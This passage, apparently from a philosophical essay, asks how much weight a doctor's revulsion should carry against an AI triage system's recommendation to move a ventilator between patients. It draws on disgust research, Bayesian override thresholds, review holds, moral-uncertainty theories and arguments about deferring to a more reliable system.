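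*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined the results of 50 experiments, some unpublished, on whether disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgments harsher. The average effect was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19), where *d* is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average disgusted participant judged about as harshly as someone at the 54th percentile of the control group. The average was 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical method to fill in the studies apparently missing from the published record, the estimate fell to −0.01.

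Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper bound. Someone made to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, in which case moral disapproval rather than disgust could explain the harsher ratings. They did find a somewhat larger effect, d = 0.21, on judgments of acts that aren't moral offences, but only 13 experiments had tested this. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, whose work was among the research reviewed, objected in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. Landy and Goodwin (2015) answered in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

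One result that seemed to survive the meta-analysis was that disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects than disgusting pictures. In the most striking case, a 2011 experiment, 57 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water before judging six stories, including one about a man who eats his dead dog and one about a politician who takes bribes. Those who drank the tonic judged far more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22). A d of 1.09 would put the average tonic drinker at about the 86th percentile of the water drinkers.

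*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues) repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. People who drank the tonic found it disgusting, rating it 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness. But their average rating of the stories, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 100, was 70.65, compared with 68.94 for people who drank water and 71.29 for people who drank punch. Some analyses found a small difference between tonic and water, but disgust is unlikely to explain it, because people who drank the pleasant-tasting punch judged the stories at least as harshly as those who drank the tonic.

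Other unpleasant experiences may affect moral judgment as much as disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had some participants put a hand in imitation vomit and others in ice water or water at room temperature. The ice water produced the most severe moral judgments. In a second experiment, the vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for offences against bodily or sexual purity than for other offences, so disgust may still have a narrow effect of its own.

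There is better evidence that easily disgusted people judge morality more severely in general. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between sensitivity to disgust and the severity of moral judgment, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. This doesn't establish that disgust causes the severity, because some people may react strongly to everything. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Re-evaluating moral disgust*, found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts extreme judgments, including judgments about many things besides morality.

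The philosopher Joshua May concludes from this research that disgust hardly influences moral judgment. He compares it to tiredness, which can make a judgment slightly harsher without being part of how people tell right from wrong. In the hypnosis study, disgust raised the average rating for a bribery story from 78.73 to 91.28 out of 100, but people who felt no disgust also condemned the bribe. In *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust*, May (2018) argues that disgust usually follows a moral judgment. People who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than people who give it up for their health do, and Americans became more disgusted by cigarettes after they came to disapprove of smoking.

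If May is right, disgust corrupts moral judgment less than Nussbaum and Kelly fear, though it also gives it less support than Kass hopes. Suppose the doctor thinks, "Disconnecting A seems wrong to me, and besides, it disgusts me." If the judgment caused the disgust, the doctor is counting one piece of evidence twice. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the original judgment was.

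The experiments tested disgust caused by something other than the act, such as a drink or a smell, while the doctor's revulsion comes from thinking about the act itself. They make it unlikely that a bad smell on the ward explains the doctor's objection, but they can't show whether people who are revolted by an act have usually noticed something wrong with it.

### Moral dumbfounding

Another group of studies seems to show that people condemn acts without having any reason to. Haidt and his colleagues described to participants acts that break a taboo but apparently harm nobody, such as consensual sex between adult siblings or eating a dog that is already dead. Many participants condemned the acts, and the interviewer then explained why each reason they gave did not apply. Some still insisted the act was wrong while admitting they couldn't say why. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*. He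 takes it as evidence that feelings produce most moral judgments and that people search for reasons afterwards.

May objects that these studies neither manipulated disgust nor measured it directly, but asked participants how much the acts "bothered" them. He adds that people can judge by principles they are unable to state, as they do with grammar. Participants may also have had better reasons than the interviewers recognized. In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues reported that many people did not believe the assurance that the siblings' act would do no harm. People can also condemn an act for its risk when no harm results, as they do when a drunk driver gets home safely.

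Other work by Royzman, which Landy and Goodwin review, suggests that moral judgments depend largely on beliefs about harm, even when an act is disgusting. Participants read stories in which somebody could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Their beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* likewise attributes the connection between disgust and condemnation to perceived harm.

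A doctor who can't explain their revulsion may still have noticed something real. But without an explanation, colleagues have nothing to examine, and the longer everyone looks for a reason without finding one, the less likely it is that one exists.

### Horror without nausea

Kelly's objections and nearly all the experiments concern the queasy disgust people feel at rotten meat. But people also call a betrayal "disgusting" when it doesn't make them feel sick. May notes that William Miller, who wrote a book on disgust, applies the word chiefly to cruelty, betrayal, hypocrisy and fawning. May also cites evidence that people often use it to express anger when an offence isn't physically repellent. Whether moral offences can provoke real, physical disgust remains unresolved, according to *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025).

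The distinction between disgust and horror at cruelty affects how much revulsion counts as evidence. Landy and Goodwin point out that dirt and insects can disgust people when nobody has done anything wrong, whereas anger is typically a response to an offence. Horror at cruelty resembles anger in this respect, because a person can't feel it without believing that someone is making another suffer. That belief may be false, but if it is true, it is at least relevant to whether the act is wrong.

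The doctor's revulsion seems to be of this second kind. Intensive care staff routinely disconnect ventilators from patients who have recovered and from patients who have died, and the physical procedure is much the same. If the doctor recoils only when the patient is A, who could still recover, the tubes and fluids can't be the cause, and Kelly's point about poisons and parasites has little bearing on the case.

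Horror at apparent cruelty can still be mistaken. A bystander at an amputation in the early nineteenth century, before anaesthesia, would have seen several men hold a patient down while another sawed through his leg. If the operation was the patient's best chance of survival, the bystander would have been mistaken to conclude that it was wrong, even though the pain was real. Revulsion of this kind draws attention to a harm but may not reflect the good that the harm achieves.

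### Contagion, heuristics and training

Some philosophers have tried to explain how disgust could be a guide to wrongdoing. Alexandra Plakias suggests that moral disgust protects society as ordinary disgust protects the body. It responds to behaviour that is both bad and contagious, and keeps people away from it.

Fischer doubts that disgust identifies wrongdoing by tracking behaviour that spreads. A great deal of bad behaviour spreads by example, such as hiding tips from the tax authorities or taking office supplies home, and hardly anyone finds it disgusting. Contagion also doesn't explain why the worst acts are wrong. Fischer describes the case of Johnny Ray Johnson, who raped and killed Leah Joette Smith in 1995. The crime was wrong because of what Johnson did to her, and it would have been just as wrong if nobody else had ever been tempted to do anything similar. A doctor might still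 worry that taking one patient's ventilator will make it easier to take the next, but the doctor can state that prediction and others can examine it whether or not anyone feels disgust.

Fischer proposes that disgust triggers a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that people apply without noticing. The rule is that an act is wrong if it is disgusting and members of one's community wouldn't do it. Such a rule can justify a belief even if the person can't explain why the rule works, but not in areas where it keeps failing. Fischer imagines a man called Steve who is disgusted by various sexual practices but repeatedly finds that he has no good argument against them. Steve is also disgusted by dog fighting and factory farming, and he easily finds reasons that support those reactions. He should therefore ignore his disgust at an unfamiliar sexual practice, but if a new way of treating animals disgusts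 him, he may trust that feeling for a while, even before he has found a reason for it.

This is more useful than asking whether disgust is reliable in general, because a person can check a record area by area. But as Fischer acknowledges, disgust indicates that an act breaks a community's rules, and a community can have bad rules. The doctor's revulsion may show quite reliably that doctors don't take ventilators from patients who are benefiting from them. But the two sides in the triage debate disagree about whether doctors should take them, and the revulsion can't settle that.

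McConnell and Kennett think an intuition has authority only if reflection and experience have trained it. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Karen Jones between creatures that only track reasons and creatures that can also respond to them as reasons. A shark's instincts usually lead it to food, but it will keep taking baited hooks because it can't step back and ask whether this fish is different. A trainee surgeon can question an instinctive reaction in this way. The trainee feels disgust at the first operations, sets it aside because the patient needs the surgery, and eventually stops feeling it.

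McConnell and Kennett accept that feeling is sometimes a better guide than reflection. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and can think of no argument against it, but compassion leads him to keep helping Jim. They point out, however, that a feeling of this sort can equally come from prejudice or fear, and that a person can't tell which from the feeling alone. They conclude that repugnance may be a reason to proceed with caution but doesn't justify ending the discussion. On that view, an operator's repugnance would more readily justify putting a recommendation on hold than refusing it.

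Surgeons learn from experience to ignore a misleading reaction, but experience can also wear down a reaction that was right. Kass would raise this difficulty with their account. He quotes Dostoyevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything.

### When revulsion is informative

In July 1942 a German reserve police battalion received orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in occupied Poland. The commander let men who didn't feel up to the task step aside, and about a dozen did at once. Others dropped out after the shooting had started. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the policemen's later testimony for *Ordinary Men* (1992), found that most of those who stopped cited physical revulsion rather than moral principle.

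The policemen's revulsion was right, although they apparently couldn't or wouldn't explain it. Besong describes a fictional man, Roger, who condemns a coworker's interracial marriage because it disgusts him. Roger's revulsion is wrong, though he might feel just as sure of it as the policemen did. The two cases can be told apart, but not by the intensity of the feeling.

One test is whether the person can name a victim. The policemen could point to the people they were shooting. Roger can't point to anyone the marriage wrongs, since both partners chose it and his own discomfort is hardly an injury. Naming someone who suffers isn't quite enough, because the amputation patient suffers for his own benefit and may have agreed to it. Revulsion is more informative when the person harmed gets nothing in return. The ventilator case meets this condition, because A would lose his best chance of living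 so that B could have one. But refusing the transfer would harm B, and the doctor's revulsion at the transfer doesn't reflect that harm.

Another is whether the reaction persists after reflection and a change of viewpoint. Roger's would probably weaken if he imagined being the husband, or asked himself what the couple had done wrong. The doctor can imagine being B's physician, or explaining to B's family why B won't get the ventilator. If keeping A connected then seems just as terrible, the original revulsion mostly reflected the doctor's viewpoint. But if taking a ventilator from a patient who is using it still seems worse than failing to provide one, the doctor has probably found a moral disagreement with the software.

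Imagining a switch in another room is also a change of viewpoint, but the policemen's later operations show that it can mislead. Their superiors left much of the shooting to auxiliaries and had the battalion round people up for deportation to death camps. The policemen found this easier to bear, though the victims still died. If the doctor's revulsion persists when a switch replaces the doctor's hands, that is a good sign that it is more than a reaction to physical closeness. If it disappears, either it was only such a reaction, as Singer would suspect, or distance has hidden something the doctor was right to notice. The doctor then has to look for a reason that doesn't depend on the feeling.

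Revulsion is also stronger evidence when people with different biases share it. The members of Parliament who heard Viscount Helmsley in 1912 were all men, and many of them stood to lose influence if women could vote, so their shared revulsion was worth little more than one man's. Ten doctors who trained in one hospital may likewise have learned a reaction from the same teachers. The doctor's revulsion would be stronger evidence if it were shared by patients waiting for a ventilator, nurses, ethicists and doctors from countries with different rules. Agreement adds little support in the ventilator case, because ethicists, practitioners and the public disagree about it. But a plan to take a ventilator from a patient merely because a donor's relative wanted it would revolt nearly all of them.

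In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long taken opposite views of expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only when the situation contains regular cues and the expert has had long practice with feedback good enough to learn them. A nurse who senses that a premature baby has an infection soon finds out from tests whether the hunch was right. Stock pickers get feedback too, but the market may be too irregular for them to learn much from it. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy.

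No test can show a doctor that a past decision was morally wrong. Doctors can consider whether they later regretted it, whether the people affected accepted the explanation, and whether reviewers with no stake in the case agreed, but this evidence is weaker because each part of it involves another moral judgment. Even this feedback is scarce for the ventilator decision, since the German physicians interviewed about it had never faced it. The doctor treating A may have learned from withdrawing treatment from many patients who were certain to die, but A will probably live if he stays on the ventilator. A hospital that records its doctors' objections could later tell them what happened to the patients and what the reviewers concluded. Without that feedback, doctors might work for many years without learning which of their strong reactions to trust.

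## How should revulsion be weighed against the recommendation?

Revulsion can be evidence that an act is wrong without being strong enough evidence to justify refusing it. How much weight the doctor should give it depends on how often the software recommends wrong acts, and on how much more often the doctor recoils from wrong acts than from acceptable ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two. Nobody knows the true figures for moral overrides, so the figures in the examples below are invented.

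### Updating on revulsion

Suppose that 5% of the software's recommendations are morally mistaken, and that the doctor feels revulsion at 60% of the mistaken ones and 6% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are mistaken, and the doctor feels revulsion at 30 of them. The other 950 are sound, and the doctor feels revulsion at 57 of them. The doctor therefore feels revulsion 87 times, and the recommendation is mistaken in 30 of those cases, or about 34%.

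The calculation is shorter in odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a signal appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, which here is 60% divided by 6%, or 10. Then:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds of a mistake rise from 1:19 to 10:19, which is again a probability of about 34%. Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare.

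If a doctor still recoils from 60% of mistaken recommendations but also from 30% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and revulsion raises the probability of a mistake from 5% to just under 10%. The absence of revulsion lowers that probability. Of the 913 recommendations that don't revolt the first doctor, 20 are mistaken, or about 2%.

### The override threshold

A 34% chance that the recommendation is wrong doesn't settle what to do, because the doctor can err in two ways. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is mistaken, *F* the cost of following a mistaken recommendation, and *O* the cost of overriding a sound one. Following has an expected cost of *pF* and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*O*. The doctor should override when *pF* is larger, which happens when:

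p > O / (O + F)

A doctor should override a recommendation when the probability that it is wrong exceeds a threshold set by how bad each error would be. If wrongly following is four times as bad as wrongly overriding, the threshold is 20%, and a doctor who puts the probability at 34% should override. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the same doctor should follow the recommendation despite finding it revolting.

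Medical researchers derived the same formula decades ago to work out when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not used it widely. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that, under Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, a physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. A mistaken recommendation corresponds to the disease, and an override to the treatment. Just as a physician may reasonably treat a deadly infection that the patient probably doesn't have, an operator may reasonably override a recommendation that is probably sound.

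By the same formula, at 34%, the doctor should override if wrongly following the recommendation is more than 1.9 times as bad as wrongly overriding it. At 2%, the figure for a doctor who feels calm, the threshold is about 45 times. Revulsion therefore changes the right decision only if the ratio is between 1.9 and 45. Below that range, the doctor should follow the recommendation despite the revulsion, and above it, the doctor should override even when calm.

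### When a colleague agrees

Suppose a second doctor, with the same rates of revulsion, also finds the transfer abhorrent. If the two reactions are independent, the second multiplies the odds of a mistake by 10 again, to 100 to 19, and the probability of a mistake rises to about 84%. The reactions are independent if the first doctor's revulsion makes the second's no more likely, either among sound recommendations or among mistaken ones. If both reactions have the same cause, such as a teacher who trained both doctors to recoil from any withdrawal, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 34%.

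Most pairs of colleagues fall between these two cases. Suppose the second doctor is always revolted when a mistaken recommendation revolts the first, but only half the time when a sound one does. The second reaction then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the recommendation is mistaken to about 51%.

A colleague's calm is also evidence. If the reactions are independent, it lowers the probability from 34% to about 18%, just below the 20% threshold, so a doctor who would have overridden the recommendation based only on their own reaction should now follow it. Someone who asks five colleagues and mentions only the one who agreed hides this evidence.

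Colleagues who are calm about the recommendation may also have been influenced by a common source, the software. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people who judge information one after another and can all see the same AI signal. In one simulation of 100 people, private impressions were right 70% of the time and the AI signal 65%. If people gave the signal more than about 1.4 times the weight its accuracy justified, they followed it from the start and their own impressions stopped adding information. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should therefore describe the two patients to a colleague before revealing what the software recommended or how the doctor felt about it.

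### When a hold is worth its price

The doctor may also be able to hold the recommendation while somebody reviews it. We still assume that wrongly following is four times as bad as wrongly overriding, and we count the harm of wrongly overriding as 1. We also assume that reviewers reach the right answer 90% of the time, whether the recommendation is mistaken or sound. With a 34% chance that the recommendation is mistaken, following at once has an expected harm of 1.38 and overriding at once has an expected harm of 0.66. Waiting for the review and acting on it has an expected harm of 0.20, plus any harm from the delay. Holding is better than overriding at once if the delay adds less than about 0.45.

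Physicians face a similar choice when they can order a test before treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for them. Below the lower one they should withhold treatment, above the upper one they should treat without testing, and in between they should test first. The corresponding thresholds for a hold move together as delay becomes more expensive:

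| Price of delay (cost of a wrongful override = 1) | Follow at once below | Override at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% |
| 0.64 | 20% | 20% |

At a price of 0.2, even the doctor whose likelihood ratio is 2 should ask for a review, because just under 10% lies between the two thresholds. Revulsion that is far too weak to justify an override can still justify a hold, which fits McConnell and Kennett's view that repugnance is a reason for caution.

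A review is useful only if it can change the decision. Suppose the reviewers are right only two times in three. If they tell the doctor at 34% that the recommendation is sound, the probability of a mistake falls only to about 21%. That is still above the 20% threshold, so the doctor would override the recommendation whatever the reviewers said, and shouldn't wait for them even if waiting does no harm.

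*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) applies the same reasoning to moral inquiry in general. It gives the example of the head of a foundation with $10 million to give either to a malaria charity or to a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that improving the hens' lives has no value, but if it does, the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the malaria charity. If she thinks the balance of philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, finding out which option it favours is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75%, this is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would fund the malaria charity whichever option the arguments favoured.

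In the ventilator case, staff can keep B alive by hand for half an hour. Suppose this lowers his chance of survival from 70% to 66.5%. The delay would then lose at most 0.7 expected life-years, about 7% of the 9.6 that a wrongful override would lose. A review that is right 90% of the time is well worth that loss.

Irreversibility matters here because the reviewers can only change a decision that can still be undone. A's death would be permanent, but anybody can reverse the decision to leave him connected within the next half hour. The doctor whose likelihood ratio is 2 would follow the recommendation if forced to choose immediately, but should leave A connected while the review is under way. If the software had instead recommended moving A to another ward, with his old bed kept free for an hour, the doctor could move him while waiting for the review because the move could be reversed.

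After half an hour B will die without the machine. Letting B die is irreversible, just as disconnecting A is, so irreversibility is no longer a reason to favour A and the doctor has to return to the 20% threshold. If no review has arrived, the doctor at 34% should block the transfer and the doctor at just under 10% should carry it out.

### Disputed costs

All of this assumes that wrongly following the recommendation is four times as bad as wrongly overriding it. If the transfer is sound, blocking it loses 9.6 expected life-years. Someone who thinks that only life-years matter will say that the transfer can't be wrong if the forecasts are accurate, so there is no opposite error to weigh against that loss. Someone who thinks that disconnecting A would be killing him may consider it worse than losing any number of life-years. The ratio therefore depends on the same disagreement that revulsion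 was supposed to help settle.

In medicine, patients can often supply the missing figure, which is how bad they consider the harm of a treatment relative to the harm of the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the treatment's harm by this weight. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80% of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if the risk of a clot without it is above 2.5%. A patient who thinks a bleed is three times as bad would be equally right to take it only if that risk is above 7.5%.

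But the patient with the clot would suffer from either error, whereas A would suffer from one and B from the other. Neither man's preferences can settle how much worse one error is than the other, and the doctor's preferences have even less claim to. The hospital should therefore set that ratio before anybody knows which patients it will affect. Otherwise a doctor who has already decided can choose a ratio that gives the desired answer. For a doctor whose estimate is 34%, the people setting the ratio only have to agree on whether wrongly following the recommendation is more than 1.9 times as bad as wrongly overriding it, not on an exact figure.

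### Counting the same intuition twice

The optimizer may already account for the doctor's reaction. Suppose the hospital surveyed its doctors, found that most of them recoil from withdrawing a ventilator, and added a penalty of 5 life-years for doing so. The software still recommends the transfer because the gain of 9.6 life-years exceeds the penalty. A doctor who then overrides it out of a general horror of withdrawals counts that horror twice.

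To apply Bayes' rule, the doctor needs to know how often doctors recoil from mistaken recommendations and how often they recoil from sound ones, counting only recommendations that the software makes despite the penalty. If doctors recoil from 90% of the mistaken ones and 60% of the sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and revulsion raises the probability of a mistake from 5% to only about 7%.

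People may be prone to this kind of error. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged images with the help of an AI recommendation. To combine the recommendation correctly with what they saw, participants would have to know how often the AI gives that recommendation for images that look like the one in front of them. *Signal-dependence neglect* is the simpler assumption that, given the right answer, the AI's advice is independent of what the participant saw. The paper uses this assumption as the baseline for modelling participants' judgments, partly because a similar one fitted best in an earlier working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues.

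Revulsion at something the penalty doesn't cover keeps its full weight. If the doctor recoils because the hospital promised A that he would keep the machine, and the survey never mentioned promises, the software hasn't accounted for breaking that promise. Doctors can tell whether the penalty covers what revolts them only if the hospital tells them what the objective includes.

A doctor can also double-count revulsion independently of the software, by reasoning that because the act is so horrible, it is probably wrong, and doing it wrongly would be a catastrophe. The feeling then raises both *p* and *F*. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a parallel mistake with recurrent blood clots. Doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding a new clot, which is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, so a carelessly built model counts the clot once as a probability and again as an outcome. The doctor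 can avoid double-counting revulsion by using it only to estimate *p* and basing *F* on what the transfer would do to A.

### An unknown likelihood ratio

Operators don't know their own likelihood ratio, and they can't measure it directly because no test shows which past recommendations were morally mistaken. Studies of how often clinicians' overrides prove right don't help, because they check predictions against patient outcomes.

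A doctor can still set an upper limit on the probability that a recommendation they find revolting is mistaken. Suppose 5% of all recommendations are mistaken and the doctor is revolted by 30%. Even if that 30% includes every mistaken recommendation, only one in six of the revolting ones is mistaken, so revulsion alone can't raise the probability above 17%, which is below the 20% threshold. The doctor can calculate this without making a moral judgment about any single case, although the 5% is a guess. The chance of a mistake may be higher for recommendations with very large predicted gains, which the optimizer's curse tends to inflate.

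Doubt about the likelihood ratio also weakens the evidence, often by more than people would expect. Suppose the doctor is sure that they recoil from 60% of mistaken recommendations, but thinks it equally likely that they recoil from 6% or from 30% of sound ones. The ratio is then either 10 or 2. The doctor should average the two false-alarm rates, which gives 18%, a ratio of 3.3 and a 15% chance of a mistake. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 6 and overstate the chance of a mistake at 24%. With a 15% chance of a mistake, the doctor should follow the recommendation instead of overriding it.

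### Uncertainty between moral theories

The calculation so far treats "morally mistaken" as a single property, though the doctor may really be undecided between moral views that disagree about why the transfer would be wrong and how wrong it would be. MacAskill and colleagues propose that people in this position should *maximize expected choiceworthiness*. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option represents how strong the moral reasons for choosing it are. The agent multiplies each theory's score by their *credence* in the theory, meaning how probable they think it is, and adds up the results:

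expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (credence in each theory × the option's score on that theory)

One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, aren't a matter of chance. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same is true of mathematics. The thousandth decimal digit of π either is 7 or isn't, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. People may also be unable to tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Someone who wonders whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense may not know whether they're unsure what chickens experience or unsure which experiences matter.

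A simpler rule would be to act on whichever theory seems most probable. MacAskill and colleagues show that the result depends on how finely one divides the theories. Under this rule, an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival should follow utilitarianism, but if she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, she should follow the rival. The rule also ignores the stakes, so the doctor at 34% would have to disconnect A even if doing so wrongly were a hundred times as bad as wrongly refusing.

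In the table below, one view counts only life-years, while the other also subtracts 48 for taking a ventilator from a patient who is benefiting from it. For the third option, we assume that another hospital has a free machine and that the journey would cut B's chance of survival to 40%.

| | Only life-years count | Taking a ventilator in use is a grave wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Move the ventilator to B | 14 | −34 |
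| Keep A connected and let B die | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Keep A connected and send B elsewhere | 12.4 | 12.4 |

With only the first two options, the doctor should keep A connected if their credence in the second view is above 20%. This is the same override threshold as before, because wrongly following loses 38.4 and wrongly overriding loses 9.6. Adding the third option changes the answer far more than refining the probabilities could. Sending B elsewhere is only 1.6 worse than the transfer on the first view and 46.4 better on the second, so it is the best choice for anyone whose credence in the second view is above about 3%. An operator should look for an alternative that is nearly acceptable on both views before working out how much weight to give a feeling of revulsion.

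### Comparing theories

The result in that example depended mostly on the figure of 48 life-years, and it isn't obvious where such a number could come from. Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that many moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, don't assign scores at all. Theories that do assign them can use different scales. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten leaves its recommendations unchanged but gives it ten times as much influence in the sum.

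Choosing the scale carelessly can produce absurd results. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the policy has the higher expected choiceworthiness unless the agent is more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters.

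MacAskill and colleagues answer that comparisons are often possible, especially when two views differ on a single issue. Two utilitarians who agree about humans but disagree about whether animals count can use the value of a human life as a common unit. The same approach works in the ventilator case, because supporters of both views value the years A and B would live. Life-years can serve as the common unit, but supporters of the second view still have to decide how many would justify taking a ventilator from A.

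For theories that cannot be compared, MacAskill and colleagues would rescale the scores so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. When there are only two options, this makes the gap between them equally large on both theories. The override threshold then becomes 50%, so the doctor at 34% must follow the recommendation. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that such rescaling discards information about the stakes. An agent who found Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion that tells people to take it easy, equally likely would have to give them equal influence. Yet a grave duty seems to deserve more weight than advice to relax, even when the agent finds both theories equally likely.

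### When one theory dominates

If moral theories keep their different stakes, a theory with enormous stakes can decide the outcome alone. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is 99% sure that utilitarianism is right and gives 1% credence to an absolutist view that lying is never permissible. If that view makes lying infinitely bad, it outweighs everything else and Doug must let ten people die. A doctor with a 1% credence that disconnecting A is infinitely wrong would likewise have to refuse, whatever the evidence. If the doctor also has some credence that abandoning B is infinitely wrong, both options are infinitely bad and the method can't rank them.

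MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny chances of infinite value cause the same problem in ordinary decision theory, so whatever solves it there should solve it here. They also suggest that absolutism might only rank acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another, in which case it would contribute no infinite score.

Baker doubts that the borrowed solutions will work. One is to cap how much value anything can have, but a person who is really uncertain about morality has to give some credence to theories without a cap. Another is to ignore hypotheses known to be false. That may deal with a mugger who promises astronomical rewards for a wallet, but people don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Any theory also has an *amplified* version, with the same verdicts and explanations but stakes a million times higher, and ordinary moral argument gives no grounds for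 preferring one to the other. The view that only life-years count has an amplified version too, so the doctor's choice could depend on which amplified theory seemed very slightly more likely, and the doctor has no evidence about that.

Some philosophers would replace the sum with a negotiation. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats theories as parties that bargain over what to do, with more power for those the agent finds more probable. This requires no common scale and is less vulnerable to extreme theories, though not immune. But when there are only two options, the standard bargain can be a lottery weighted by credence. The doctor would then disconnect A with a probability of 66% and otherwise leave him connected, which would be hard to defend to either family. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of maximizing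 expected choiceworthiness.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a bargaining approach that divides resources among moral theories in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in each. This suits a charity's budget better than a single ventilator, which can't be divided. A hospital with a hundred ventilators could try something like it by exempting a third of them from reallocation, but whether a patient could lose a ventilator to someone else would then depend on which machine they happened to get.

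Makins would keep the sum but change its inputs. The agent asks how much they would want an option if a theory were true, and uses the strength of that desire instead of the theory's own score. Since people seldom want anything infinitely, this usually keeps absolutist theories from dominating the sum, and it puts all the numbers on the agent's own scale. It does so by counting the agent's other desires too, including self-interest, which Makins regards as a proper part of rational choice. That is reasonable for someone deciding how to spend lottery winnings, but less suitable for a doctor, whose wish to avoid distress shouldn't help decide whether B lives.

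An operator can at least detect when an extreme theory is dominating the decision. With the invented rates, once wrongly following the recommendation is more than about 45 times as bad as wrongly overriding it, the doctor should refuse even when the recommendation causes no revulsion. Revulsion then no longer affects the decision, which depends almost entirely on one very large number. Anyone who believes in that number is in effect proposing a constraint, and should defend it as a constraint.

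## Should an operator defer to a system that judges better?

A doctor who weighs revulsion against the software's recommendation assumes that their own judgment still counts. Some philosophers deny this when the other judge is better. On their view, the doctor should *defer*, which means adopting another's judgment because the source is reliable rather than because one sees the reasons for it.

### The track-record argument

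Suppose a doctor and a system each judge whether 1,000 proposed transfers are right. The system judges 90% correctly and the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 720 | 180 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 260 transfers, and the system is right about 180 of those. A doctor who always follows the system makes 900 correct decisions. A doctor who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements makes 850, and one who overrides it in all of them makes 800. On average, each override makes the results worse, even though it may feel justified at the time.

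This holds only if the doctor has no signal of when the system is wrong. Suppose the doctor feels revulsion in 60 of the 80 disagreements where the system is wrong, and in 30 of the 180 where it is right. If the doctor overrode the system only in those 90 cases, 930 decisions would be correct, so a doctor who judges worse than the system overall can still improve on its decisions.

The argument also leaves out how bad each error is. Suppose that in all 260 disagreements the system recommends the transfer and the doctor objects. The system is wrong in 31% of them. If wrongly following it is four times as bad as wrongly overriding it, the doctor should override whenever the system is more than 20% likely to be wrong. The doctor should then override in every disagreement, even though the system is usually right.

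The argument also requires someone to know that 90% of the transfers were morally right. A hospital can count how many patients survived, but that count doesn't measure whether the transfers were right.

### Preemption and total evidence

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the argument its best-known form in 1986. In one of his examples, two people refer a dispute to an arbitrator, who decides by weighing the reasons on both sides. If one of them then weighs the arbitrator's decision alongside those same reasons, the reasons count twice. Raz concluded that the decision should replace the reasons it rests on, and called this *preemption*. In 2012 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from what people should do to what they should believe.

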